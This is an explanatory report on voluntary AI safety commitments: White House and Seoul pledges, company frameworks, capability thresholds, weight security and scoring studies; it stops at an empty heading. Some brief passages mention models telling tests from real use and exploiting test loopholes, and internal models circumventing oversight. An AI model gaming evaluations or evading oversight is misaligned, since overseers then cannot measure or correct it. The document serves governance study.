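# Voluntary safety commitments by AI developers: what they cover and how they age

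## What a voluntary safety commitment is and what it usually covers

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise, not required by law, that an AI developer makes about how it will manage the risks of its AI. Most commitments cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, and a fairly short list of severe harms. Nearly every list includes large cyberattacks and help with building biological weapons. About half also include automated AI R&D, in which AI systems do the research and engineering to produce better AI, possibly faster than people can supervise. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first detailed policy of this kind in September 2023. According to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, and most management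 of AI risk is still voluntary.

### One commitment taken apart

Voluntary safety commitments are usually built from if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place first". *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024) gives a generic example. If a model can coach a novice through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction, the developer will release the model only in a form from which a determined user cannot get that coaching, and will store it only where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it.

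A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a promise calls for stronger protection. "Can coach a novice" is a vague threshold, so Carnegie defines it more precisely. The novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no specialist knowledge. The model has the ability if its advice gives this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent.

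An experiment could settle whether a model has reached the threshold by giving the model to some novices, giving a control group only search engines and textbooks, and seeing who succeeds. Nobody can run it, because success would mean the release of a weapon. Developers instead run substitutes called capability evaluations. A few of these have volunteers perform laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous pathogen. Far more often, developers give the model questions on chemistry and biology and compare its score with people's scores. These quick tests are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is unlikely to be a good adviser on weapons, but one that passes may only be good at answering test questions.

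A finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to draw out the model's best performance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of company policies by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the main techniques: training the model further so that it stops refusing harmful requests, writing better prompts, connecting it to tools, and giving it more computing time per answer. Without these techniques, testers may mistake a refusal for an inability. In a passage METR quotes, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Developers can also leave a safety margin by acting when tests suggest that a model is close to having the ability.

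The "then" half of the promise consists of two kinds of protection. Deployment safeguards limit misuse by the model's users, through trained refusals, filters, monitoring and rules about who gets access. They remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are patterns of prompting that get a model past its restrictions. To test for this, a developer can have a red team attack the system and accept the safeguards only if the team fails. Security safeguards protect the company's internal systems, above all the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model and train the refusals out of it, so theft defeats the deployment safeguards as well.

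The consequence is what the developer must do if the safeguards are not ready. In Carnegie's example, the developer may neither release the model nor keep it, which in practice means halting development once warning signs appear. This requirement is demanding, and without it the developer commits to little beyond working on safeguards.

### Three forms of promise

A joint pledge is a text that several companies sign with one or more governments, as sixteen companies did around the Seoul summit of May 2024. A safety framework is one company's own published policy for severe AI risks. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A single promise covers one action or one line of models. Anthropic (2026) records one in its log of changes to the RSP. When the company launched its model Claude Opus 4.5,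 it promised to report on the risk of sabotage by every later frontier model clearly more capable than that one. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

The forms differ in who can change them and how specific they are. No signatory can rewrite a joint pledge alone, but a text that many companies will sign tends to be general. A framework can go into detail, but its owner can revise it at any time. A single promise is narrow enough for outsiders to check; they can see, for example, whether the report on Opus 4.6 appeared. The forms also depend on one another. When OpenAI (2025) reported on its summit pledges before the Paris meeting of February 2025, it cited its own Preparedness Framework as its way of managing frontier risk. Readers who want to know what such a pledge requires of a company will usually have to read the company's framework.

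### What the promises cover

METR compared the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025 and counted how many covered each topic. Several of the companies have since revised their frameworks, but the list of topics is still a good guide to what a commitment may contain.

Some commitments involve specific kinds of documents. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument might be that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or that the safeguards would hold even if the model had it. A system card is a developer's report on the testing and safeguards of one model, usually published at release. A Risk Report covers the overall risk of a company's models. Anthropic (2026) made it a periodic requirement in February 2026, with version 3.0 of the RSP.

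| Topic | Frameworks that include it, of 12 | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | 9 on timing, 7 on elicitation | Amazon will retest a deployed model before any major update that could meaningfully raise its abilities. |
| Deployment safeguards | 12 | Google DeepMind will release a model that has reached a threshold only after an internal body accepts the safety case. |
| Security of model weights | 11 | Microsoft will protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and against insiders. |
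| Conditions for halting | 9 for release, 8 for development | G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi, will pause work on a model if it cannot reach the required level of security. |
| Internal governance | 12, counted together with outside review | At OpenAI an advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. |
| Publication and outside review | 12, counted together with internal governance | Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months and, in certain circumstances, have outside experts review it. |

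These counts make the frameworks look more alike and more complete than they are, because METR recorded only whether a topic was present. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same companies on 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The criteria are strict for such a young field, and the scores describe what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. More usefully, the paper found that most of the companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major steps like pausing development, so an outsider cannot tell whether the company has kept its word.

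A commitment's wording also determines the baseline a company measures risk against. One option is marginal risk, the risk a developer adds beyond what other developers' models already make possible. The argument for using it is that if a rival's model already gives novices dangerous help, withholding one's own protects nobody. But every developer can reason this way about the others, and Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could lower standards across the industry. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, as METR quotes it, compares the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's later releases can't make a model look safer.

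### Model weights and the RAND security levels

Training a frontier model is expensive and running it is cheap, which is why its weights are worth stealing. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites a reported $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4, against less than half a cent to have the finished model process about 750 words. A thief who copies the weights skips the first cost and pays only the second, with no filters and no monitoring. RAND's researchers identified 38 ways to attempt the theft, from guessed passwords and bribed employees to armed break-ins. They then defined five security levels by the strength of attacker that each should withstand:

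- SL1 stops amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks.
- SL2 stops most opportunistic attacks by professionals.
- SL3 stops cybercrime syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4 stops most standard operations by the world's leading state hacking groups, of the sort they can mount more than a hundred times a year.
- SL5 stops the top-priority operations of the most capable of those states.

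Several frameworks use this scale or one close to it. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASL) have a similar name, but each ASL combines deployment and security safeguards, while a RAND level measures only how well the weights are protected. The scale no longer applies once a developer releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, because there is nothing left to steal. Anyone can also remove the model's deployment safeguards.

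### What the promises assume about capability

An if-then promise works only if the developer can measure a dangerous ability well enough to convince people outside the company that the "if" has come true. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence it could use to urge other companies and governments to act. Measuring abilities this well is already difficult because the quick tests work in only one direction. Bengio and colleagues describe a newer difficulty. Models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

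Periodic testing also assumes that abilities grow gradually enough for someone to notice them in time. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer between its tests and the threshold, expressed as a sixfold increase in scale. According to its change log, Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer and that existing methods could not predict one with confidence. It judged the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. In the same revision, it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed elicitation. The longer interval is sensible if progress is smooth, but it gives a sudden jump in ability more time to go unnoticed.

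Many voluntary commitments treat public release as the main point of risk. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the company must sufficiently reduce the risk from a model that reaches the "High" threshold before deploying it, but safeguards against that risk must also be in place during development only at the upper threshold, "Critical". Yet a thief can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and a company can use such a model internally for automated AI R&D. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the model is also public. RAND treats it as a setting that needs its own protection, alongside training, research, public access and installation on a customer's machines. Companies differ in how much their commitments cover internal deployment. Google DeepMind requires an approved safety case before large-scale internal use of a model that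 has reached its threshold for machine-learning research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about legal requirements, applies its risk process to externally deployed models and only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the concern is that a model might circumvent oversight.

The last assumption is that a company promising a safeguard on its own behalf has the money and organisation to provide it alone, whatever its competitors do. This is plausible at the lower security levels. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of how to protect research know-how, found that the two lowest levels mostly amount to good industry practice. The top two could require shielded facilities, government-standard vetting of staff and limits on researchers' travel, and some of this may be impossible without help from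 the state. Google DeepMind makes a similar reservation in its framework, which recommends SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of the company's own AI research teams, but adds that the whole frontier AI field must take this on.

### How a promise can age

A commitment can fail because a company breaks it. It can also remain officially in place while the conditions that gave it meaning change. Six questions help determine what has happened to a particular commitment.

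- Do its tests still tell models apart? Once every new model passes a question set, the set no longer separates the dangerous from the harmless. The developer must then find a harder test, rely on judgement, or assume that the ability is present.
- Has the company reworded the threshold? New wording can repair a real ambiguity, and it can also move the line just as a model is about to cross it. From outside the two look much the same unless the company publishes a log of changes with its reasons. Stelling and colleagues found frameworks that had grown weaker without a clear justification.
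- Is the safeguard within reach? Companies find it easy to promise protection against threats that seem years away. Anthropic deliberately left its later safety levels largely undefined, in the hope of specifying them once it knew more. Some protections also take years to build, so a company that waits for the threshold before it starts may be too late.
- Does the risky activity fall within the promise's scope? A rule about release may leave internal deployment untouched. A rule about weights does not cover the research know-how that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied, which can leak in a conversation and could save a rival years of work.
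- What have rivals done to the cost of keeping it? A safeguard that delays a product costs more when a competitor sells something similar without one. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggested an "escape clause" for this case, under which a company may stop adhering if a developer outside the scheme is close to building more capable models. Such a clause is candid about the limits of the promise, and it leaves the promise weakest when competition is fiercest.
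- Has law taken it over? According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research institute on AI governance, company frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a framework that applies relevant parts of its voluntary policy to legal requirements in California and the EU, while the voluntary policy keeps practices that go beyond them. A company can still drop those extra practices whenever it chooses.

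## The 2023 White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments on AI by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This was the first major joint pledge by leading AI developers to a government. Anthropic published the first version of its RSP two months later, so the companies had no detailed frameworks of their own at the time. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text. The last column of the table shows which commitments cover only certain new models, under a clause discussed below.

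| Commitment | What the companies promised | Limited to certain new models? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts attack new models before major releases, looking at weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias | Yes |
| 2. Information sharing | Join or set up a forum on safety standards, and work toward sharing news of dangerous abilities and of attempts to get around safeguards | No |
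| 3. Security of model weights | Treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff who need it, and run a programme to detect insider threats | Yes |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | Offer bounties or prizes to people who report unsafe behaviour, or add AI systems to an existing bounty programme | Yes |
| 5. Labelling | Develop watermarks or records of origin for AI-generated sound and images, and tools to check them | Yes |
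| 6. Public reporting | Publish the abilities, limits, safety tests and societal risks of each significant new model | Yes |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Study bias, discrimination and privacy, and support safety teams | No |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and support education about AI | No |

Unlike an if-then commitment, this list includes tests but no thresholds or consequences. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not said how red-teaming results would affect a decision to release a model, or even whether senior managers had to see the results first. The companies also had not said how they would decide whether to publish a model's weights, an issue that divided Meta from most of the others. A company could find that its model gave real help with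 weapons, report this, and release the model anyway, arguably without breaking any of the eight commitments. It would go against only the preamble, which describes a duty to make products safe before the public gets them.

Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, after launching Apple Intelligence. The September signatories agreed to a slightly softer text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). They promised to give the listed dangers significant attention only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and to share information only as far as privacy law and their contracts allowed.

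### The scope clause

In the July text, any promise about particular models covers only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause lists OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. This exempted every model the public was using at the time, so companies could sign without going back to test any of them.

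The clause makes sense if the serious dangers lie in the next generation of models and only a few companies will build it. It also assumes that people can rank models by overall power. The companies did not say how to measure this, and a model can be mediocre overall but very good at one dangerous task.

"Current" is also ambiguous. If it means "as of July 2023", which the list of names suggests, the clause now covers practically every new general-purpose model a signatory releases, because every leading model and many small, cheap ones are far more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023. The clause was written to single out a handful of exceptional models, so the promise has become much broader without anyone revising it.

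If "current" instead means the frontier on the day of release, the promise covers only models that beat everything already available. A company that releases the second-best model would not have to red-team it or report on it publicly, however dangerous it was. This reading has the same weakness as measuring marginal risk, because a rival's release can reduce what a company has to do.

Instead of using the industry frontier as the threshold, the September text compares each signatory's models with the best one that company currently has, and covers only those that are more powerful overall. The likely reason is that the old wording would have covered few or no models from companies such as Adobe or Salesforce. Under the new wording, each signatory has to test its best new model, even a modest one. But a smaller model released alongside a flagship can be exempt, even if it is more capable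 than every model from 2023.

None of these versions depends on what a model can do, and cybersecurity shows why that matters. In 2023 the companies promised to examine how their models might help someone discover software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that by July 2026 it had given its model Mythos Preview to a set of launch partners and more than 40 other organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in critical software. It also made security professionals apply for access to some of the riskier uses of its models. The 2023 commitments called for testing this ability but contain no rule about who should have it once it exists, so Anthropic had to decide that itself.

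### Turning the promises into scores

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all 16 signatories against the text of the commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 items, two to seven per commitment, and took the wording of each item from the text. A company scored 1 for an item if its own publications showed that it had done what the item describes, and 0 otherwise. For items about a particular model, the researchers looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3.

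They used only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They started with each company's main documents, then used an AI search tool to look for more and checked the sources it returned. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and item, and the whole team discussed their disagreements.

For example, under the third commitment, the companies promised to limit access to model weights "to those whose job function requires it". To earn the point for this item, a company had to show that only staff who needed the weights for their work could access them. General cloud security and limits on access to data or code did not count.

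OpenAI scored 1 because it had described AccessManager, an internal service that controls access to sensitive resources, including model weights. Anthropic scored 0 because its RSP described tools for managing access as part of its ASL-2 security standard, but did not specifically say that they restricted access to the weights. Anthropic gained a point for mentioning a programme against insider threats, which OpenAI had not done, so each company ended with two of the three points for weight security.

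One item is worth 3.3 percentage points of the total score. OpenAI placed first with 83.3 percent and Anthropic second with 80.0 percent, so one more sentence in Anthropic's policy could have produced a tie.

The scoring was also somewhat inconsistent. Google got this same point because it limits access to necessary staff "for business purposes", though the recorded justification does not mention weights. It is hard to see why that passed when Anthropic's statement failed. The two scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the 480 decisions, which the researchers attributed largely to the vagueness of the commitments. A difference of one or two items between companies means little, but some of the differences were far larger.

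### What the scores were

Wang and colleagues report an average company score of 53.3 percent in the body of their paper and 52 percent in the abstract published in October 2025. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3 percent, but also had the least time, having signed only five months before the cut-off.

Security of model weights was the weakest area, with an average score of 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the tables. The difference comes from Palantir, which received full marks by default in the tables because the researchers did not consider it a frontier developer. Scoring Palantir zero lowers the average to 17 percent and raises the number of companies with a zero from ten to eleven. Anthropic was the only company to earn the insider-threat point by describing a programme.

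The highest average, 92.2 percent for labelling, is inflated in the same way. Half of the signatories had no flagship model that produced sound or images and received the points automatically. The other eight averaged 83.9 percent, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Many of them were already following an industry standard for recording where an image came from.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, compared with 44.6 percent for the eight that signed in September. The first group's extra time is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better.

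The scores of individual companies support this. The top six all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of frontier models, and averaged 74.4 percent. Inflection also signed in July but was not a member. It scored 36.7 percent, the same as Adobe and Stability AI, which signed in September. What a company did and whom it worked with seem to have mattered more than when it signed. The study cannot show how much the pledge changed any company's behaviour, since some would have run red teams and bounty programmes without it.

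### Whether silence should count as failure

The main objection to the study is that it treats silence as failure. A company may do more than it says, and only the sixth commitment requires it to publish anything. Wang and colleagues accept this, and add that a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security and may not be free to disclose what it has shared with a government. But they reply that the companies made these promises in public and have spoken in favour of transparency, so it is fair to judge them on what they disclose. They also argue that most companies could reveal more without any downside. At least one company met each item on weight security, so some disclosure is clearly possible.

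How well this reply works depends on the commitment. The objection fails for public reporting, where the average score was 64 percent, because the companies promised to publish. It is also weak for bounties, where the average was 34.4 percent and eight companies scored zero, because a bounty programme works only if outsiders know about it.

The objection is much stronger for weight security, because a company with excellent defences has reason not to describe them in detail. It could still say that it has an insider-threat programme, as Anthropic did, without helping a thief, so the reply holds for disclosing that a safeguard exists. But the 17 percent is evidence of how little the companies disclosed, not of how easy their models are to steal. Meta's score is even less useful as a measure of security, because the study judged the company on Llama 3.3, whose weights Meta gives away.

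In 2024 the journalist Melissa Heikkilä contacted the seven original signatories for MIT Technology Review, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, and less evidence of progress on information sharing, outside reports of flaws and public reporting. These were short answers to a reporter, but the companies had every reason to mention their achievements, and the pattern is broadly similar to the one in the scores.

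The method can also be too generous. Every company received a point for joining a forum, because all 16 belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. They gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere, because the commitment text set no standard for what would be enough.

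They propose that each commitment require companies to provide evidence that they have kept it. For example, companies could publish a report six months after signing that lists what they did for each commitment. Without such a requirement, outsiders can't tell whether a company that discloses nothing has kept its promise.

### After the change of administration

The companies said they intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The law firm DWT expected this to take some time, and its *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) says the pledges would provide "some measure of accountability" in the meantime. The commitments do not specify whose regulations count, or who decides that they cover the same issues. Signatories could disagree about whether a state law such as California's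 SB 53 is enough or a federal law is needed.

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The commitments did not depend on that order, and Wang and colleagues note that the government did not undo them. They had no end date or renewal date, so they stayed formally in place after the administration that had promised to remind companies of them left office.

Anthropic had kept a public page matching its actions to its pledges, which Wang and colleagues recommend as a model for other developers. By early March 2025, the company had removed several of the 2023 commitments from its website. The watchdog group The Midas Project noticed that the removed pledges included those on sharing information about risks and on research into bias, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. The company left up its separate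 Biden-era commitments on sexual abuse images. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, then said that the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

Anthropic updated the page in July 2026. The company notes beside each practice which pledges it serves, including the G7 code of conduct, the 2024 Seoul commitments and the White House pledge on sexual abuse images. These notes do not mention the 2023 commitments, though the omission is not a withdrawal. Much of what Anthropic promised in 2023, such as red-teaming, bug bounties and reports on new models, still appears on the page as current practice, but the company now presents this work as meeting other promises.

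Some of the 2023 promises also appear in later texts. The companies that signed at the Seoul summit affirmed their commitment to internal and external red-teaming, as quoted in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*. Nine of the 16 White House signatories signed at the summit: the original seven, plus Cohere and IBM. The White House secured a new set of voluntary commitments in a September 2026 accord.

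## The 2024 Seoul commitments and the company frameworks they produced

The White House commitments called for tests but did not require any particular response to a bad result. A second joint pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, added such a requirement ten months later. The UK and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024 that 16 organisations had agreed to it. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Most of the company frameworks that exist today appeared between the two summits.

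### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an archive of AI policy documents, has eight numbered paragraphs under three headings: managing risk, accountability and transparency. The five paragraphs on managing risk amount to an if-then commitment with blanks for each company to fill in. The company promises to:

1. Assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should consider the model's abilities, the setting in which people will use it and how well the safeguards work.
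2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduces it, and monitor how close each model is to them. The company must explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations.
3. Explain how it will choose and apply safeguards, including security for unreleased model weights.
4. Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguard can achieve this, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.
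5. Keep investing in its ability to do all of this.

In paragraph six, on accountability, companies promise to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to keep the first five promises. Under transparency, they promise to publish how they are keeping them, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share the withheld details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. They must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks and compliance, so a company that involves no outsiders can meet this requirement by saying so.

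The fourth promise is the strongest. It covers development as well as release, and it makes no exception for a company whose rivals proceed without safeguards. But how much it restricts a company depends on thresholds that the company sets itself. Companies are supposed to seek input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, but none of these actors has a veto. Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore both keep the promise, even if one released its model and the other didn't.

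The scope also changes as models improve. The commitments cover only general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of "the most advanced models", so a company that falls behind the leaders has fewer duties, even if its own models become more dangerous every year. One reading of the White House scope clause has the same effect.

The companies also reserved the right to change their "approaches", which the text equates with paragraphs I to VIII, as the science develops, provided they announce the changes publicly and give their reasons. Read literally, this allows them to change even the promise not to deploy, and only the three general headings are fixed. A company that dropped its halting rule and published an explanation could argue that it was still following the Seoul text.

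The signatories also affirmed a list of current best practices that repeats the eight White House commitments of 2023 almost item by item. Seven of the signatories had not made the White House commitments: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, Mistral in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, Zhipu in China and xAI in the United States.

### Who published a framework

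There was some reason to doubt that the companies would keep their commitments. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers had agreed to let their models be tested before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute access for this testing, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

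Four more companies signed the Seoul commitments on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. The table gives the record of all 20 signatories, according to METR's online list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| What they published | Signed in May 2024 | Signed in February 2025 |
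|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| A related document | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Nothing | Inflection, Mistral, TII, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarised its existing governance practices, which do not amount to a framework for severe risks. Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

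The twelve companies in the top row were on time or at most a few weeks late. METR's March 2025 update to its comparison of frameworks already listed all twelve. The main qualification is that METR at first listed xAI's framework as a draft, which was later replaced by a finished version.

The companies that missed the deadline have mostly stayed silent. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework almost 16 months after the deadline. For Inflection, TII, 01.AI and MiniMax, METR's undated list is the best available record. The Seoul text did not assign anyone to check on the signatories and set no penalty for missing the deadline, so the main pressure has come from watchdogs. The Midas Project graded each signatory on a public tracker. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report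 from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, the project found that companies had fallen short but credited several, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing risks that safety experts had warned about.

### The twelve frameworks compared

The next table summarises the frameworks as METR quoted them in December 2025. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A dash means METR recorded or quoted no such promise.

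| Company | Risk domains | Form of threshold | Security promise | Halting condition | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN, automated AI R&D; cyber under study | Described abilities | Stop most attackers, including organised crime and insiders | Pause training of equally capable models until security is ready | Yearly check on whether it followed its procedures |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Described abilities, two levels | Six required practices, including access control and audits | Halt development at the upper level until safeguards are specified | Outside tests if warranted and feasible |
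| Google DeepMind | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Described abilities | Recommended levels based on RAND's scale | Continue only if it judges the risk acceptable | – |
| Meta | Cyber, chemical and biological | Whether the model uniquely enables a catastrophic scenario | Access for a few experts, plus protection as far as "commercially practicable" | Stop development if a critical risk cannot be reduced | Outside experts where appropriate |
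| Microsoft | CBRN, cyber, advanced autonomy | Described abilities, four levels | Stop most cybercrime groups and insiders | Pause development and release if it cannot reduce a risk enough | Outside security red teams where appropriate |
| Amazon | CBRN, cyber, automated AI R&D | Described abilities | Prevent unauthorised access to weights | No release until safeguards work | – |
| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | Test scores | Stop a motivated attacker without state backing | No release unless the scores are met | Outside tests of cyber ability |
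| G42 | Biological, cyber | Described abilities | Four levels, the highest for state-backed theft | Pause development if security falls short | Yearly review of the framework |
| Magic | Cyber, AI R&D, self-replication, biological | Coding score that triggers further tests; described abilities | Make theft extremely difficult, eventually even for states | Halt development if the tests are not ready | Outside advisers may help with tests |
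| Naver | Loss of control, misuse | – | – | Release only with proven safeguards | – |
| Cohere | Malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination, insecure code | – | Strict limits on access to unreleased weights | – | Customers may run their own tests |
| Nvidia | Cyber, CBRN, manipulation, discrimination | – | Access for essential staff at first | Pause development "when necessary" | – |

Most of the frameworks address biological weapons and cyberattacks. Cohere's differs most from the Seoul text, under which companies were to focus on severe risks. It addresses insecure code and discriminatory output, which are real problems for the businesses that buy Cohere's models but much less severe than the catastrophes the other companies describe.

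By METR's count, Naver, Cohere and Nvidia have no capability thresholds. The Seoul text allows thresholds based on other factors, such as estimated risk or the setting in which people use a model, but says it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. Most companies with capability thresholds describe in words what a model would be able to do. xAI and Magic rely more on test scores, which outsiders can check more easily.

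The frameworks differ most clearly from the Seoul text on halting development and deployment. The fourth Seoul commitment covers both, but METR found conditions for halting both in only six of the twelve frameworks: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment, Magic and Nvidia only for halting development, and Cohere had neither. Several companies have since revised these rules, including Anthropic, which in February 2026 replaced its promise to pause.

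### What the wording commits a company to

A commentator in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* called the pledge close to the best that could be hoped for in May 2024, but added that people paid almost no attention to what the existing frameworks contained or whether companies followed them. In a December 2025 study written at the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues assessed what the frameworks contained. They gave 780 scores using 65 weighted criteria, and for each score they published quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

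The criteria fall into four dimensions. The "best practice" column shows what a company would score if it matched the highest-scoring company on every criterion.

| Dimension | What a good framework would contain | Median score | Best practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Ways to find known and unknown risks and work out how they could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | A stated limit on acceptable risk, with measurable thresholds derived from it | 17% | 39% |
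| Risk treatment | Safeguards specified in advance, with checks that they keep working | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Clear decision-makers, independent oversight and disclosure | 20% | 75% |

Companies received some of their weakest scores on commitments to look for risks that nobody has yet identified. Most scored near zero because their frameworks list familiar dangers and have no process for noticing new ones. For loss of control, most companies described research they hoped to do rather than protections they would use.

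No company scored 25 percent or higher for defining its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it is willing to accept. This weakens the rest of the framework, because a threshold is supposed to keep risk below some limit, and nobody can tell whether it is set correctly if the company has never stated that limit. A stated limit would also make it obvious when a company relaxed its standards.

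Independent oversight was similarly rare. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75 percent, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25 percent for mentioning a similar role without much detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

Vague wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its promise. Stelling and colleagues conclude that it also makes it hard to predict what the company will do and to judge whether its planned response would be adequate. Nvidia, for example, promises to have ways to pause development "when necessary", but Nvidia decides when that is, so almost nothing it did would clearly break the promise. G42 promises more specifically to pause when security falls short, and if it broke that promise, an auditor with access to the company could establish that it had.

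The usual reply is that the field is young. Aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their rules, and a precise rule written too early could measure the wrong thing. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage, and that leaving room for discretion may be sensible while so much is technically uncertain. In its own framework, Microsoft defends thresholds stated in words as more flexible while understanding of the risks is still "nascent and evolving".

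Judging by the scores, this defence seems to work better for some weaknesses than for others. A company that adopted all the best practices would score only 39 percent in risk analysis, as one would expect if nobody yet knows how to do it well. In governance it would score 75 percent, while the median company scores 20 percent. Companies do not need new science to appoint a risk officer or involve auditors, and banks have long done both. Older industries also learned much of what they know from accidents, and Stelling and colleagues warn that some AI accidents could be too large or irreversible to learn from.

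The scoring required some subjective judgement. It covered only documents, so a company could raise its score by writing a better policy without following it.

### The AI Safety Index

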